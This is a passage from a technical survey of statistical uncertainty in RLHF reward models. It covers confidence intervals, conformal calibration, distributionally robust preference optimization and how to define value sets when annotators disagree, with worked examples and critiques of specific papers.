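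Pessimism also needs a baseline, because only differences in reward have a confidence interval. In the table the baseline is B. If the developers measure everything against C instead, C's gap is zero, while the worst cases for A and B are −1.64 and −2.04, so the pessimistic choice is C. The baseline can therefore change a pessimistic policy, although Zhu and colleagues write that it does not change the resulting policy. Their claim is true for a policy based on the estimate alone. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the features that appear most often in the data as the baseline. This leads back to B and seems sensible, but the data do not determine which baseline to use.

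Developers usually can't compute the worst case directly for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a common penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the original one, serves a similar purpose. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) penalizes answers whose internal representations are far from those of answers by the model before reinforcement learning, and proves that this is equivalent to pessimism within that representation. The paper also uses the distance in a χ² test and flags answers with a p-value below, for example, 1% as likely cases of reward hacking, where an answer earns a high fitted reward without being good. The null hypothesis is that the answer comes from the earlier model's distribution. Rejecting it shows only that the answer is unusual, so an unusually good answer could also be flagged.

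### Annotators who differ in reliability

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward gap by a scale k(x) that depends on the annotator's characteristics x, such as age, education and experience with language models:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x)·(r(s, A) − r(s, B))))

An annotator with a high scale usually picks the answer with the higher reward. One with a scale of zero picks at random, and one with a negative scale tends to pick the answer with the lower reward. All annotators share a single reward function, so the model allows for carelessness but not opposed values. Liu and colleagues fix part of the scale in advance, because doubling every scale and halving every reward would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

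For large samples, their 95% interval for the reward of an answer is

θ̂ᵀφ ± 1.96 · √(φᵀSφ / n)

where S is an estimated covariance matrix that includes the extra uncertainty from estimating the scales. In simulations with three reward parameters, these intervals contained the true reward in 92–94% of trials with 200 comparisons, about 92% with 400 and about 95% with 600. The simulated annotators followed the model exactly, so this tests the large-sample approximation and not the model.

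Liu and colleagues then fitted the model to 42,306 pairs from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, using 2,048 features. For annotators somewhat familiar with language models, the scale was 0.203 higher than for the reference group, with an interval from 0.196 to 0.210. This interval is probably too narrow because the method treats the pairs as independent. They derived the pairs from scores that each person gave to several answers, so the same scores count more than once. Similarly, copying each of the 100 judgements on A and B a hundred times would shrink the interval for A and B to 0.37–0.45 without adding any information.

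Their test for a gap between the rewards of two answers has the opposite problem. It adds the variances of the two rewards as if their errors were independent, on the grounds that the answers come from different language models. But both rewards use the same estimate θ̂, so they share much of their error, and the shared part cancels in the difference. The correct variance is zᵀSz/n. If the two errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.9, the correct interval is less than a third as wide as the one the test uses.

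In one example, two answers had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183. Over 805 prompts, one language model had only six more significant wins than losses against another. With intervals this wide, a margin of six is weak evidence about which model is better.

### Choosing among many answers

Liu and colleagues also apply pessimism to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward function selects one. They choose the answer with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimate. They prove that the expected loss shrinks like 1/√n, with a factor that depends on how well the data cover the best answers.

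The proof uses an ellipsoid for all the parameters at once. With 2,048 parameters and 95% confidence, it extends about 46 standard errors in every direction, whereas the interval for a single answer extends 1.96. Using a union bound to cover 128 answers together would widen each interval to only about 3.5 standard errors. As with the earlier sets for a single linear constraint, the decision requires far less than a set that contains the whole parameter vector.

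In the experiment, a second reward model scored the selected answers to 805 prompts:

| Answers to choose from | Score with highest estimate | Score with highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Pessimism raised the score by 0.7–2.2%. It did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, including those with three variants that had extra penalties, though all the comparisons used the same prompts.

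The table also shows that the score fell by about 17% under both rules when the number of candidate answers rose from 40 to 128. Having more candidates should help, but it also makes the fitted reward more likely to rate some answer highly for the wrong reasons. The lower bound did not prevent the drop. Because the judge is itself a model fitted to preferences, the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the pessimistic choices.

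### Comparing measures of uncertainty

*RewardUQ* compares four methods, each of which gives every answer a reward and an uncertainty u:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a fixed language model
- an ensemble of eight lightly retrained versions of the whole model
- a model trained directly on preferences, with random parts switched off 20 times
- a Bayesian linear reward on fixed features, which gives an ellipsoid like that of Zhu and colleagues

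The interval for an answer is its reward plus or minus a multiple of u. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. If T predictions are correct and F are wrong, and CT and CF of these are confident, the score is

CT / (T + 0.2·F) − CF / (F + 0.2·T)

If a test on 1,000 pairs gives 800 correct predictions and 200 wrong ones, and 400 of the correct predictions and 40 of the wrong ones are confident, the score is 400/840 − 40/360 = 0.37. Making every interval very wide gives a score of zero because no prediction is confident.

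A separate measure checks the bounds on choice probabilities. It groups pairs with similar upper bounds and adds a penalty if annotators chose the answer more often than the group's average upper bound. Very wide intervals incur no penalty, so the measure is useful only together with the score.

The researchers tuned the methods on about 62,000 preference pairs, repeated the training on two other datasets, and tested on a standard benchmark. The Bayesian linear reward scored highest in most settings but scored below the ensemble of small networks on the first dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods with fixed features did much better when they started from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. When they started from a general-purpose model, the two methods that retrain the language model did better. Larger models brought diminishing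 gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

These intervals have no stated confidence level. The Bayesian method multiplies u by 0.5, and its formula for u omits a weight of at most one quarter on each comparison, so u is at most about half the correct standard error. For the 60 of 100 annotators, with a single feature and a negligible prior, the method gives a gap of 0.41 ± 0.05 instead of ± 0.40. A developer can still use such intervals to rank pairs by uncertainty, but can't use them to limit the sample risk α without adjusting them. *RewardUQ* also doesn't test whether a better score leads to a better language model after training.

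### When no reward function fits

A confidence interval for a reward gap accounts only for chance in who was asked. It depends on the assumption that a reward function exists and produces choices according to the Bradley–Terry model. Data on a single pair of answers cannot contradict this assumption, because every preference share corresponds to some reward gap. With three answers, the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the model therefore implies that 69% prefer A to C.

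*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a test of whether pairwise data fit any Bradley-Terry-Luce model, and warns that the model's guarantees can't be trusted if the data don't fit. The test needs roughly as much data as estimating the rewards.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example of preferences that no reward function fits. Three people each have a consistent ranking, such as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that a single person's choices can also form a cycle when different attributes decide different comparisons.

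Suppose annotators judge each of these pairs 30 times and choose the favorite 20 times. The confidence region contains every reward function whose predicted shares pass a G-test on all three shares together, with a threshold of 7.81. The best-fitting function gives all three answers the same reward and has a statistic of 10.2, so the region is empty.

If some Bradley–Terry reward function were true, the confidence region would be empty with probability at most α. An empty region is therefore evidence against the model, but not evidence that anyone was irrational. It also leaves the developers without a robust decision, because every policy satisfies a constraint that must hold for all reward functions in an empty set.

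A poor fit can shrink the region before it becomes empty, and the small region can be mistaken for a precise estimate. When each favorite is chosen in 14 of 21 comparisons, the lowest statistic is 7.1 and the test still accepts a few reward functions. The region is then only about 30% as wide as one from the same number of choices that fit the model perfectly.

The ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues is never empty, because it always contains the estimate at its center. With millions of choices from the cycle, it would shrink around equal rewards for all three answers and predict a 50–50 split for pairs that split 67–33. Developers who use it need a separate test of the model.

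A small sample rarely reveals a cycle, so failing to find one is weak support for the model. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) therefore reverses the hypotheses, so that the null is that the majority preferences are inconsistent and rejecting it supports a consistent ranking. The statistic measures how far the data are from the nearest inconsistent pattern, and the threshold at the 5% level is 4.23 for any number of answers.

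Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A to B, 60 of 100 prefer B to C and 70 of 100 prefer A to C. The statistic is 8.1, which is high enough to confirm the ranking. If the first two counts are 55 instead, the statistic is 2.0, which is too low. But the Bradley–Terry model requires more than a consistent ranking. If 95 of 100 preferred A to C in the first case, the test would confirm the ranking just as easily, although the model predicts 69 from the first two counts.

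Other checks test more of the Bradley–Terry model. If A ranks above B and B above C, the model implies that people prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds significant violations of this rule in every combination of language model and dataset it tested, which matters for developers who replace human annotators with language models. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, simulates choices from the fitted model to see how many cycles chance alone would produce. It also checks how well the fitted strengths predict held-out pairs.

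Most preference datasets for language models are hard to test for cycles. Toyoda's test needs the same number of judgements on every pair, but annotators often judge a pair of answers only once before moving on to another prompt. When researchers derive pairs from one person's scores, as Liu and colleagues did, that person's pairs for a prompt can't form a cycle, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is right.

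## Calibrating reward uncertainty on held-out feedback

A shop can size its uncertainty set on held-out days because it knows what customers bought each day. Developers who hold out 1,000 human comparisons cannot size an uncertainty set for a reward function this way. Their records contain choices or ratings but never the reward itself, so the developers cannot measure the error in an estimated reward.

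Developers calibrate reward uncertainty by checking predictions against something they can observe, such as a choice, a rating or a known answer. The statistical guarantee applies directly to that observed quantity, and any statement about the reward needs a further assumption about how the reward relates to it.

### From held-out choices to reward gaps

The most direct attempt comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, who construct sets for the reward gap itself. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human choices without first fitting a separate reward function. DPO reads a reward off the trained model:

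reward of an answer = β · ln(its probability under the trained model / its probability under the original model)

The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from the original model, as measured by relative entropy (KL divergence).

1. Train a pilot model with DPO on one part of the labelled comparisons.
2. Score each comparison in the other part by −ln of the probability that the pilot gives to the annotator's choice. Use the conformal rank rule at level γ to find a threshold. For a new pair, keep every choice whose score is at or below it, which leaves A, B, both or neither.
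3. Keep every reward gap Δ under which the annotator's choice would be among the kept choices with probability at least 1 − γ/ε.

Here ε is the accepted probability that the final set misses the true gap, and it has to be larger than γ. If only A survives step 2, the Bradley–Terry model turns step 3 into

Δ ≥ ln((ε − γ)/γ)

where Δ is the reward of A minus the reward of B. If both choices survive, or neither does, every gap stays in the set.

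The proof does not require observed rewards. By the conformal guarantee, the next choice falls outside the kept choices with probability at most γ, averaged over prompts and calibration samples. By Markov's inequality, the probability for a particular prompt and calibration sample exceeds γ/ε in at most a fraction ε of cases. Step 3 discards the true gap only in those cases.

Suppose ε = 10% and γ = 2%. On half of all pairs, 99% of annotators agree, and on the other half 60% do. The pilot predicts these shares perfectly, and there are plenty of held-out comparisons. Choices that the pilot gave a 1% probability make up 0.5% of the records, and choices that it gave a 40% probability make up another 20%. The threshold is therefore 40%.

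| Annotators who agree | True gap | Choices kept | Set of gaps | Preference the final model aims for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | Favorite only | 1.39 and above | 80% |
| 60% | 0.41 | Both | Every gap | 50% |

Both sets contain the true gap, so coverage is 100%, more than the required 90%. But the sets are very wide. Even with perfect predictions and unlimited held-out comparisons, one is a half-line and the other is the whole line.

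The guarantee weakens if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. If the true choice probabilities differ from the model's by t on average, the bound on the probability of missing the gap rises from ε to ε·(1 + t/γ). In the example, a difference of 2 percentage points doubles the bound to 20%, and a difference of 18 points raises it to 100%, which guarantees nothing. For a single pair, though, some reward gap always matches the choice probability, so unless the reward has a meaning apart from people's choices, the set covers only the log-odds of a choice.

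### A worst case over preferences

In the earlier work on confidence sets for rewards, pessimism meant choosing the answer with the highest worst-case reward. Liu and colleagues instead apply the worst case to the model's fit. They train the final model on a third dataset of unlabeled prompts and candidate answers. For each pair of answers, they take the reward gap in the set that gives the model's predicted preferences the lowest expected log-likelihood, and they train the model to maximize that log-likelihood.

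Let z be the model's own reward gap in favor of A, and σ the logistic function. If only A survived step 2, the objective is

ln σ(z) − (γ/ε) · max(z, 0)

The first term is the ordinary DPO objective. It keeps rising with z, so it pushes the predicted preference toward 100%, even after one careless choice. The second term stops the preference at 1 − γ/ε, or 80% in the example. If both choices survived, the objective is highest at z = 0, where the two answers keep their relative probabilities from the original model.

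When γ is at least half of ε, the best z is zero even if only A survived. The main language-model experiment used ε = 30% and γ = 20%, which would have left the model nothing to learn if the choices had been pairwise.

The experiment used rankings of six answers, which can still be informative at these levels but restrict the rewards only weakly. A list of six rewards stays in the set if it gives the kept rankings a total probability of at least one third. Six equal rewards meet this condition whenever at least 240 of the 720 possible rankings are kept.

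### An error that more prompts do not remove

Liu and colleagues bound the loss in performance compared with the best possible model, where performance is the average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the original model. With probability at least 1 − α, the loss is at most a constant times the sum of three terms:

- the error that remains because the chosen class of models may not contain the best one
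- a conformal term, (γ/ε)² + (1 − (γ/ε)²)·(η + γ + ln(2/α)/m), capped at 1
- a sampling term, (d + ln(2/α))/n

For pairwise choices, η is the share of pairs for which step 2 keeps both choices or neither, and m is the number of held-out comparisons. In the sampling term, d measures the complexity of the model class and n is the number of unlabelled prompts. In the example, the conformal term stays at 0.54 no matter how large m and n are.

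The bound's form is more useful than its numerical value. For pairwise choices, the constant includes a factor of at least 27,000 even if no reward gap exceeds 1, so the bound is usually larger than any possible loss.

An upper bound that doesn't go to zero might only reflect a loose proof. The lower bound rules this out. Liu and colleagues construct a problem in which the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the model class contains the best model. After some pilot samples, the loss is nevertheless, with probability at least 1/16, no less than a constant times

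d/n + (1 − 2γ/ε)² · (γ + 1/m)

for γ below ε/2. The first term shrinks with the number of prompts at the same rate as in the upper bound, while the second does not depend on n at all. Increasing m removes 1/m but leaves γ.

The table shows how such an error can arise. The targets of 80% and 50% come from the levels γ and ε, so more prompts only bring the model closer to the wrong targets.

Changing the levels reduces some errors but increases others. If γ is below 0.5% in the example, neither choice is ruled out on any pair and the model learns nothing. If ε rises to 50%, the target for the clear pairs improves from 80% to 96%, but the guarantee then covers only half of the gaps. The second term of the lower bound falls to zero as γ approaches ε/2, but this doesn't justify choosing that value, because every target is then 50%. The bound applies to this method on one constructed problem and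 doesn't limit what other methods can learn from comparisons.

In simulations with known rewards, the loss fell as the number of prompts grew and then leveled off above zero, as the theory predicts. When Liu and colleagues dropped the conformal restriction and took the worst case over all distributions of rankings, the loss was higher at every sample size, so the conformal sets did contribute information.

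The gains on real rankings were small. The comparison used an 8-billion-parameter model and 3,000 test prompts to measure how many of the 720 rankings a prediction set needs to reach a given coverage. The method needed 2.78% fewer than ordinary DPO, averaged over 50 coverage levels and three training runs. It predicted 66.6% of pairwise preferences correctly, compared with 66.5% for DPO. These results measure how well the models predict rankings; whether the reward uncertainty sets contain the true rewards cannot be checked on such data.

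### Ratings as the observed value

If annotators rate answers on a scale, developers can use the rating as the reward. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* with helpfulness scores, overall quality scores and harm severity ratings, each from a different dataset.

Their reward model predicts quantiles that divide the range of possible ratings into intervals of equal probability. For each held-out answer, they find the smallest k for which the narrowest block of k neighboring intervals contains the actual rating. The conformal rule selects one of these values of k, and a new answer gets the narrowest block of that many neighboring intervals. They hold out 20% of the training data and set ε to 10%.

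The block is guaranteed to contain the next rating with probability at least 90% on average. As the sample grows, coverage also approaches 90% for almost every individual answer, if the estimated quantiles converge to the true ones and the ratings for each answer have a single peak. Because the block is an interval for a single future rating, it doesn't shrink to a point as data accumulate. If people rate an answer very differently, its interval stays wide even when the developers know the distribution of ratings perfectly. A wide interval can therefore reflect disagreement, a lack of data or both.

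Pan and colleagues propose using the width in a training method that generates several answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. In their example, a good answer has a reward of 8 and a long, repetitive one has an undeserved 20. The group's mean is 9, so the advantages are −0.15 for the good answer and +1.66 for the repetitive one.

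They interpret the width as noise and subtract the average noise variance from the group's variance to get a signal variance. They then recompute each advantage with the square root of the signal variance in place of the group's standard deviation, and multiply it by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of the answer)

The group's variance in the illustration is about 44. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the repetitive answer and 4 for each of the other three. The signal variance is then 16, so the recomputed advantages are −0.25 for the good answer and +2.75 for the repetitive one, and the weights reduce them to −0.20 and +0.38. The undeserved reward has much less influence, but training still pushes the model away from the good answer and toward the repetitive one. Reweighting cannot reverse the direction because the weights are always positive and the mean stays at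 9.

The formula also overstates the noise variance by a factor of four. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645 to get a standard deviation, but for a normal distribution that width is twice 1.645 standard deviations.

Pan and colleagues tested how well each method predicted ratings, using only the half of the test answers for which that method's estimated uncertainty was lowest. Their method explained 54.3% of the variance in helpfulness scores, compared with 52.7% for the best competitor. The figures were 79.4% and 77.0% for overall quality, and 98.5% and 95.5% for severity of harm. The half differed from method to method, so the methods were not predicting the same set of ratings.

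Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking in their abstract, but they leave broader tests of training with these intervals to future work. They also warn that the intervals may become unreliable when training changes the kinds of answers the model gives. The ratings used for calibration cover only answers from before that change.

### Sets of answers

*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calibrates conformal sets of answers, rather than rewards or preferences, using prompts with known answers. An answer fits well if the model gives it a high probability or, when probabilities are unavailable, if the model repeats it often. The stated guarantee is that a set includes a correct answer with probability at least 50% or 80%, depending on the chosen coverage.

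The method uses these coverage levels as weights in training. A comparison between two answers from the 80% set gets weight 0.8, one between two answers from the 50% set gets 0.5, and one between an answer from each gets the average, 0.65. The rationale is that a set with higher coverage is more reliable. This is true of the set as a whole but not of the individual answers in it, because a set usually reaches higher coverage by admitting more doubtful answers. The conformal guarantee therefore does not support the weights.

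The weights may still work in practice. Chen and colleagues trained three language models on three datasets with two training methods, and GPT-4o scored the results out of 100. The weighted version scored higher in all 18 comparisons, by 0.31 to 1.62 points. GPT-4o also chose its summaries over those from ordinary DPO in 56% to 64% of cases. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment on ranked answers, an adapted version predicted 66.5% of preferences correctly, the same as ordinary DPO.

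Each calibration set had only 100 samples, so the actual coverage of an 80% set typically varies by about 4 percentage points from one calibration set to another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that small calibration sets can make the reliability estimates inaccurate.

### Balls around the preference data

Developers can do without a reward by placing an ambiguity set around the distribution of prompts, answers and choices, then training for the worst distribution within a given radius. This addresses a separate worry, that future users will ask different questions or want different things from the annotators.

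Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, use balls based on Wasserstein distance and on relative entropy as uncertainty sets. For a fixed radius, they prove that the estimated parameters approach those of the best robust model at the rate n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. The theorem doesn't show how large the radius must be for the ball to contain the preferences of future users.

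The practical algorithms are even further from using a statistical radius. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty on the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the data. This approximates the worst case when the radius shrinks like 1/√n, as sampling error does. But a difference between annotators and future users doesn't shrink when the developers collect more data from the same annotators.

The relative-entropy version weights each comparison in proportion to e^(loss/τ). The developers choose the temperature τ, and the radius then depends on the losses. Suppose half of the comparisons have a loss 0.2 higher than the other half. With τ = 0.1, the harder half gets 88% of the weight, and the relative entropy of the weighted distribution from the data is 0.33. If the losses differ by only 0.02, the same τ gives a relative entropy of 0.005.

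Xu and colleagues trained small models on preferences for text that expresses mostly fear, then gradually changed the scoring toward anger. Ordinary DPO deteriorated, while both robust versions stayed stable.

They also trained larger models on preferences from an existing reward model and tested them on general benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model with τ = 0.005, the instruction-following score rose from 0.62 to 0.72 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.24, but the multistep reasoning score fell from 0.44 to 0.34. These benchmarks measure abilities rather than preferences, so they give little information about whether the ball contained the right users.

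The effect of the radius is easier to see in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025), which uses total variation distance. With a radius ρ, the worst case can move a share ρ of the weight from the easiest training comparisons to the hardest. A radius of 0 is ordinary training, and at ρ = 1 each step uses only the hardest comparison in its batch. Mandal and colleagues tried six radii and compared the results on benchmarks that differed from the training data. All scores are percentages.

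| Radius | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The best radius is 0.2 in the first column, 0.8 in the second and 0.4 in the third. The reward model's average gain at 0.2 is within the standard errors. Its score rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on difficult chat questions. At larger radii its performance fell sharply, which Mandal and colleagues attribute to the very large class of shifts the model must then be robust to. Mislabelled comparisons may also contribute, since they tend to have high losses and so receive more weight.

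These radii were chosen by tuning and have no associated coverage level. A benchmark that shares no prompts with the training sample is at distance 1 from it, the largest possible value. Balls of radius 0.2 or 0.4 therefore exclude the benchmark, so the gains at those radii cannot come from covering the new distribution. Developers could instead try to measure how far preferences have moved, but this requires feedback from the new users, and with enough of it they could train on it directly.

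### A penalty set by the KL coefficient

Developers often lower a reward in proportion to its uncertainty. With several reward models, for example, they subtract a multiple of the variance from the average reward and tune the multiple. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive the multiple instead of tuning it.

They start from a distribution p for the unknown reward r of an answer. An adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q but pays β times the relative entropy between Q and p. The worst case is

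min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q, p) } = −β · ln E_p[e^(−r/β)]

If p is normal with mean μ and variance s², this equals

μ − s²/(2β)

The penalty is the variance divided by twice the KL coefficient β, so there is no separate parameter to tune. As β grows, the result approaches the average reward. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest reward that has nonzero probability under p, which for a group of reward models is the lowest of their scores.

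The penalty equals s/(2β) standard deviations, so less certain rewards get a stricter bound, as the table shows for normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1. The formula therefore does not correspond to a fixed coverage level, and the derivation does not use one.

| Standard deviation of the reward | Penalty | Penalty in standard deviations | Probability that the reward is above the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
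| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 0.33 | 0.54 | 1.65 | 95% |
| 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 99.99997% |

The link to the training objective also depends on setting two coefficients equal. One limits how far the language model moves from the original, and the other limits how far the adversary moves from p. Hahami and colleagues set them equal "for simplicity" and note that they can differ. If the adversary's coefficient is c·β, the penalty becomes s²/(2cβ), and c must also be tuned. When they replace the adversary with a Bayesian average over the uncertainty, the term changes sign and becomes a bonus, μ + s²/(2β).

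The normal approximation can fail badly when reward models disagree. Suppose eight of ten models give an answer a reward of 2 and two give it 0. With β = 0.1, the exact worst case is 0.16, but the normal formula gives −1.96, far below the lowest reward. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem for small β, but still recommend the normal formula as a default for small groups of models, because such groups are too small to estimate more than the mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% for five models.

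Fixing the multiple at 1/(2β) also makes the calibration of s more important, because the multiple can't be tuned to partly compensate for variances that are too small. For example, the Bayesian method in *RewardUQ* gives at most about half the correct standard error, which would reduce the penalty to a quarter or less of its correct value. Correcting s would again require held-out feedback, which consists of choices and ratings.

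## Sizing a set of values when annotators disagree and no label is the truth

Developers who calibrate reward uncertainty on human ratings treat the rating as the truth. Medicine has a simpler version of the same problem. Confirming a skin condition can take an invasive and expensive test, so labels usually come from dermatologists looking at photographs. When they disagree, the majority opinion usually counts as the correct label.

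### When the majority vote counts as the truth

Suppose all experts agree on half of the cases and split 60–40 between two conditions on the other half. A model predicts these shares perfectly, and a clinic wants sets of diagnoses with 90% coverage. If the clinic calibrates on majority labels, the model always gives the "correct" label a probability of at least 60%, so the conformal rule keeps only the top diagnosis for each patient. These sets always contain the majority diagnosis, but they contain a randomly chosen expert's diagnosis only 80% of the time.

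In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) found the same gap in real data on 1,949 skin cases with 419 possible conditions. They calibrated the sets for 73% coverage of the majority label, but the sets covered only 62% of the dermatologists' combined opinion. Some sets left out conditions the dermatologists considered highly plausible.

Their remedy is to calibrate on the spread of opinion:

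1. Convert the opinions on each held-out case into a share for each condition.
2. Draw several labels for the case at random, in proportion to these shares.
3. Score all the drawn labels and use the conformal rank rule to set the threshold.

With ten labels per case, coverage of expert opinion reached an average of 73% over 100 random splits of the data. This required larger sets, which grew from an average of 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The clinic in the example would have to keep both conditions for the disputed half of its patients.

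Coverage in the experiment was higher than the proof guarantees. Using ten labels per case lowers the guarantee from 1 − ε to 1 − 2ε, which is only 46% here, because labels from the same case are not equivalent to labels from separate cases. Drawing a single label per case restores the full guarantee but makes the actual coverage vary more. A third version comes close to the full guarantee by setting aside some calibration data to correct for the repeated labels.

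The shares also depend on how the analyst combines the opinions. The dermatologists ranked the conditions they considered plausible, and a first place counted 1, a second place ½, and so on. If one doctor ranks eczema first and psoriasis second, and another lists only psoriasis, eczema gets 40% and psoriasis 60%. Counting only first places would give each condition 50%. Stutz and colleagues therefore guarantee coverage only of the labels that such experts would give under the chosen rule. They call this "the best one can hope for", because nobody observes the true condition.

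### Sets of label distributions

A set with two diagnoses does not show whether the experts are split or the model is unsure. Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, instead build a set of possible shares. A credal region is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, so it is an ambiguity set for a single case. If the model gives label k the score sₖ, the region contains all shares λ with

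Σ λₖ·sₖ ≥ τ

The value of τ is chosen using held-out cases with known shares, so that the region contains the next case's shares with probability at least 1 − ε. Coverage was close to this target on simulated data, skin images and everyday photographs.

But a region of this form can never show that experts disagree. The weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the label with the highest score, so any nonempty region includes the possibility that every expert picks that label. Caprio and colleagues discuss two skin images whose regions include unanimous agreement on "medium risk", and classify all the uncertainty about them as reducible with more data. With this score, the same conclusion would follow for every image.

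*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) avoids this by using scores such as the distance between the predicted and actual shares. If the model predicts a 60–40 split and the threshold is 15 percentage points, the first share lies between 45% and 75%, which rules out unanimity. They tested the method on 3,113 pairs of sentences, for which 100 people each had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Average coverage over ten random splits met or exceeded the target.

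If 60% of the population would choose a label, the share in a sample of even 100 people has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The guarantee applies to the sample shares, and extending it to the population requires a further assumption. If sampling noise changes the score by less than e with probability at least 1 − δ, the analyst can calibrate at the stricter level (ε − δ)/(1 − δ) and add e to the threshold. For ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the stricter level is 5.3%. In simulations, the unadjusted sets contained the population shares as often as required in almost all settings, even with one label per case, because noisy labels make the sets larger.

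Some statisticians reject the goal of building a set that contains the true distribution. Caprio and colleagues mention the tradition of Bruno de Finetti and Peter Walley, in which a probability only expresses someone's judgement, so there is no true distribution. This objection is weaker when the target is a share of an actual population, because a census could count it.

### Three things a value set could contain

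A value set is a set of reward functions that the developers treat as acceptable descriptions of what people value. To size it with a hypothesis test, they have to decide what it should contain. The table gives three options for the simplest case, a comparison of answers A and B.

| Target | Null hypothesis | Sample that tests it | Meaning of 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of judgements | A share p of the population prefers A | Random members of the population | 95% of such surveys give a set that contains the true share |
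| Judgement after reflection | A share p would prefer A after a stated procedure | Random members who complete the procedure | The same, for the share after the procedure |
| Value independent of judgement | A is better than B by Δ | None without an assumption that links judgements to value | The set contains Δ in 95% of samples if the assumption holds |

For the first target, the developers must decide who belongs to the population and how to word the question. They can test the second once they fix a procedure, such as having people hear the best arguments on both sides and answer again a week later. They can then use the sample to estimate what people would answer after this procedure, but not what they would answer after some ideal reflection that nobody has carried out.

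We have no direct sample of the third target. Suppose people would give the same answers whether A is better than B by 1 or worse by 1. A valid 95% confidence region must contain −1 in at least 95% of samples when −1 is the truth. The samples have the same distribution when +1 is the truth, so the region also contains −1 in at least 95% of those samples. Collecting more labels doesn't change this, so ruling out the wrong value requires an assumption about how judgements depend on value.

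### Is the distribution of judgements enough?

There is a good case for stopping at the first target, because anyone can check a claim about a population by repeating the survey. A claim about reflected judgements or true value depends on someone deciding what counts as reflection or error, and developers who decide this could discount the views they dislike. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes alignment as a political question about whose judgements count, and a survey at least makes the answer public.

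Developers can also address many complaints about raw judgements by changing the population or the question. If annotators lack the relevant facts or answer too quickly, developers can instead ask people who have read the facts or taken a week to answer. The second target is then the first with a different population, and any evidence about the third target also depends on somebody's judgement.

One objection is that such a guarantee concerns annotators' opinions rather than the truth. If every dermatologist mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole, the distribution of opinions puts 100% on the mole, and a set that contains this distribution satisfies its guarantee even though the diagnosis is wrong. Many people think their values can be wrong too. Someone who decides they were wrong to prefer a flattering answer believes they have corrected a mistake, not just changed the share of people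 who like flattery.

Robust decisions are meant to protect against being wrong, but with enough labels, the uncertainty set for a population share shrinks to a point even if the whole population makes the same error. If a model persuades people to like its answers, the new distribution of labels becomes the truth that the set has to contain.

Which case is stronger depends on what the developers want to claim. The first target is enough to claim that users enjoy one joke more than another, since there is little to know beyond the users' reactions. But ratings are only evidence of whether an answer is dangerous, so a claim about danger needs more than the first target.

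### A reward gap that nobody holds

Even the first target is a distribution, and a single reward function can misrepresent it. Suppose 60% of people always prefer A to B and 40% always prefer B to A. As the number of people grows, the uncertainty set, here a Bradley–Terry interval, shrinks to a reward gap of 0.41, which none of them has. A person with this gap would choose A only 60% of the time, but everyone here makes the same choice every time.

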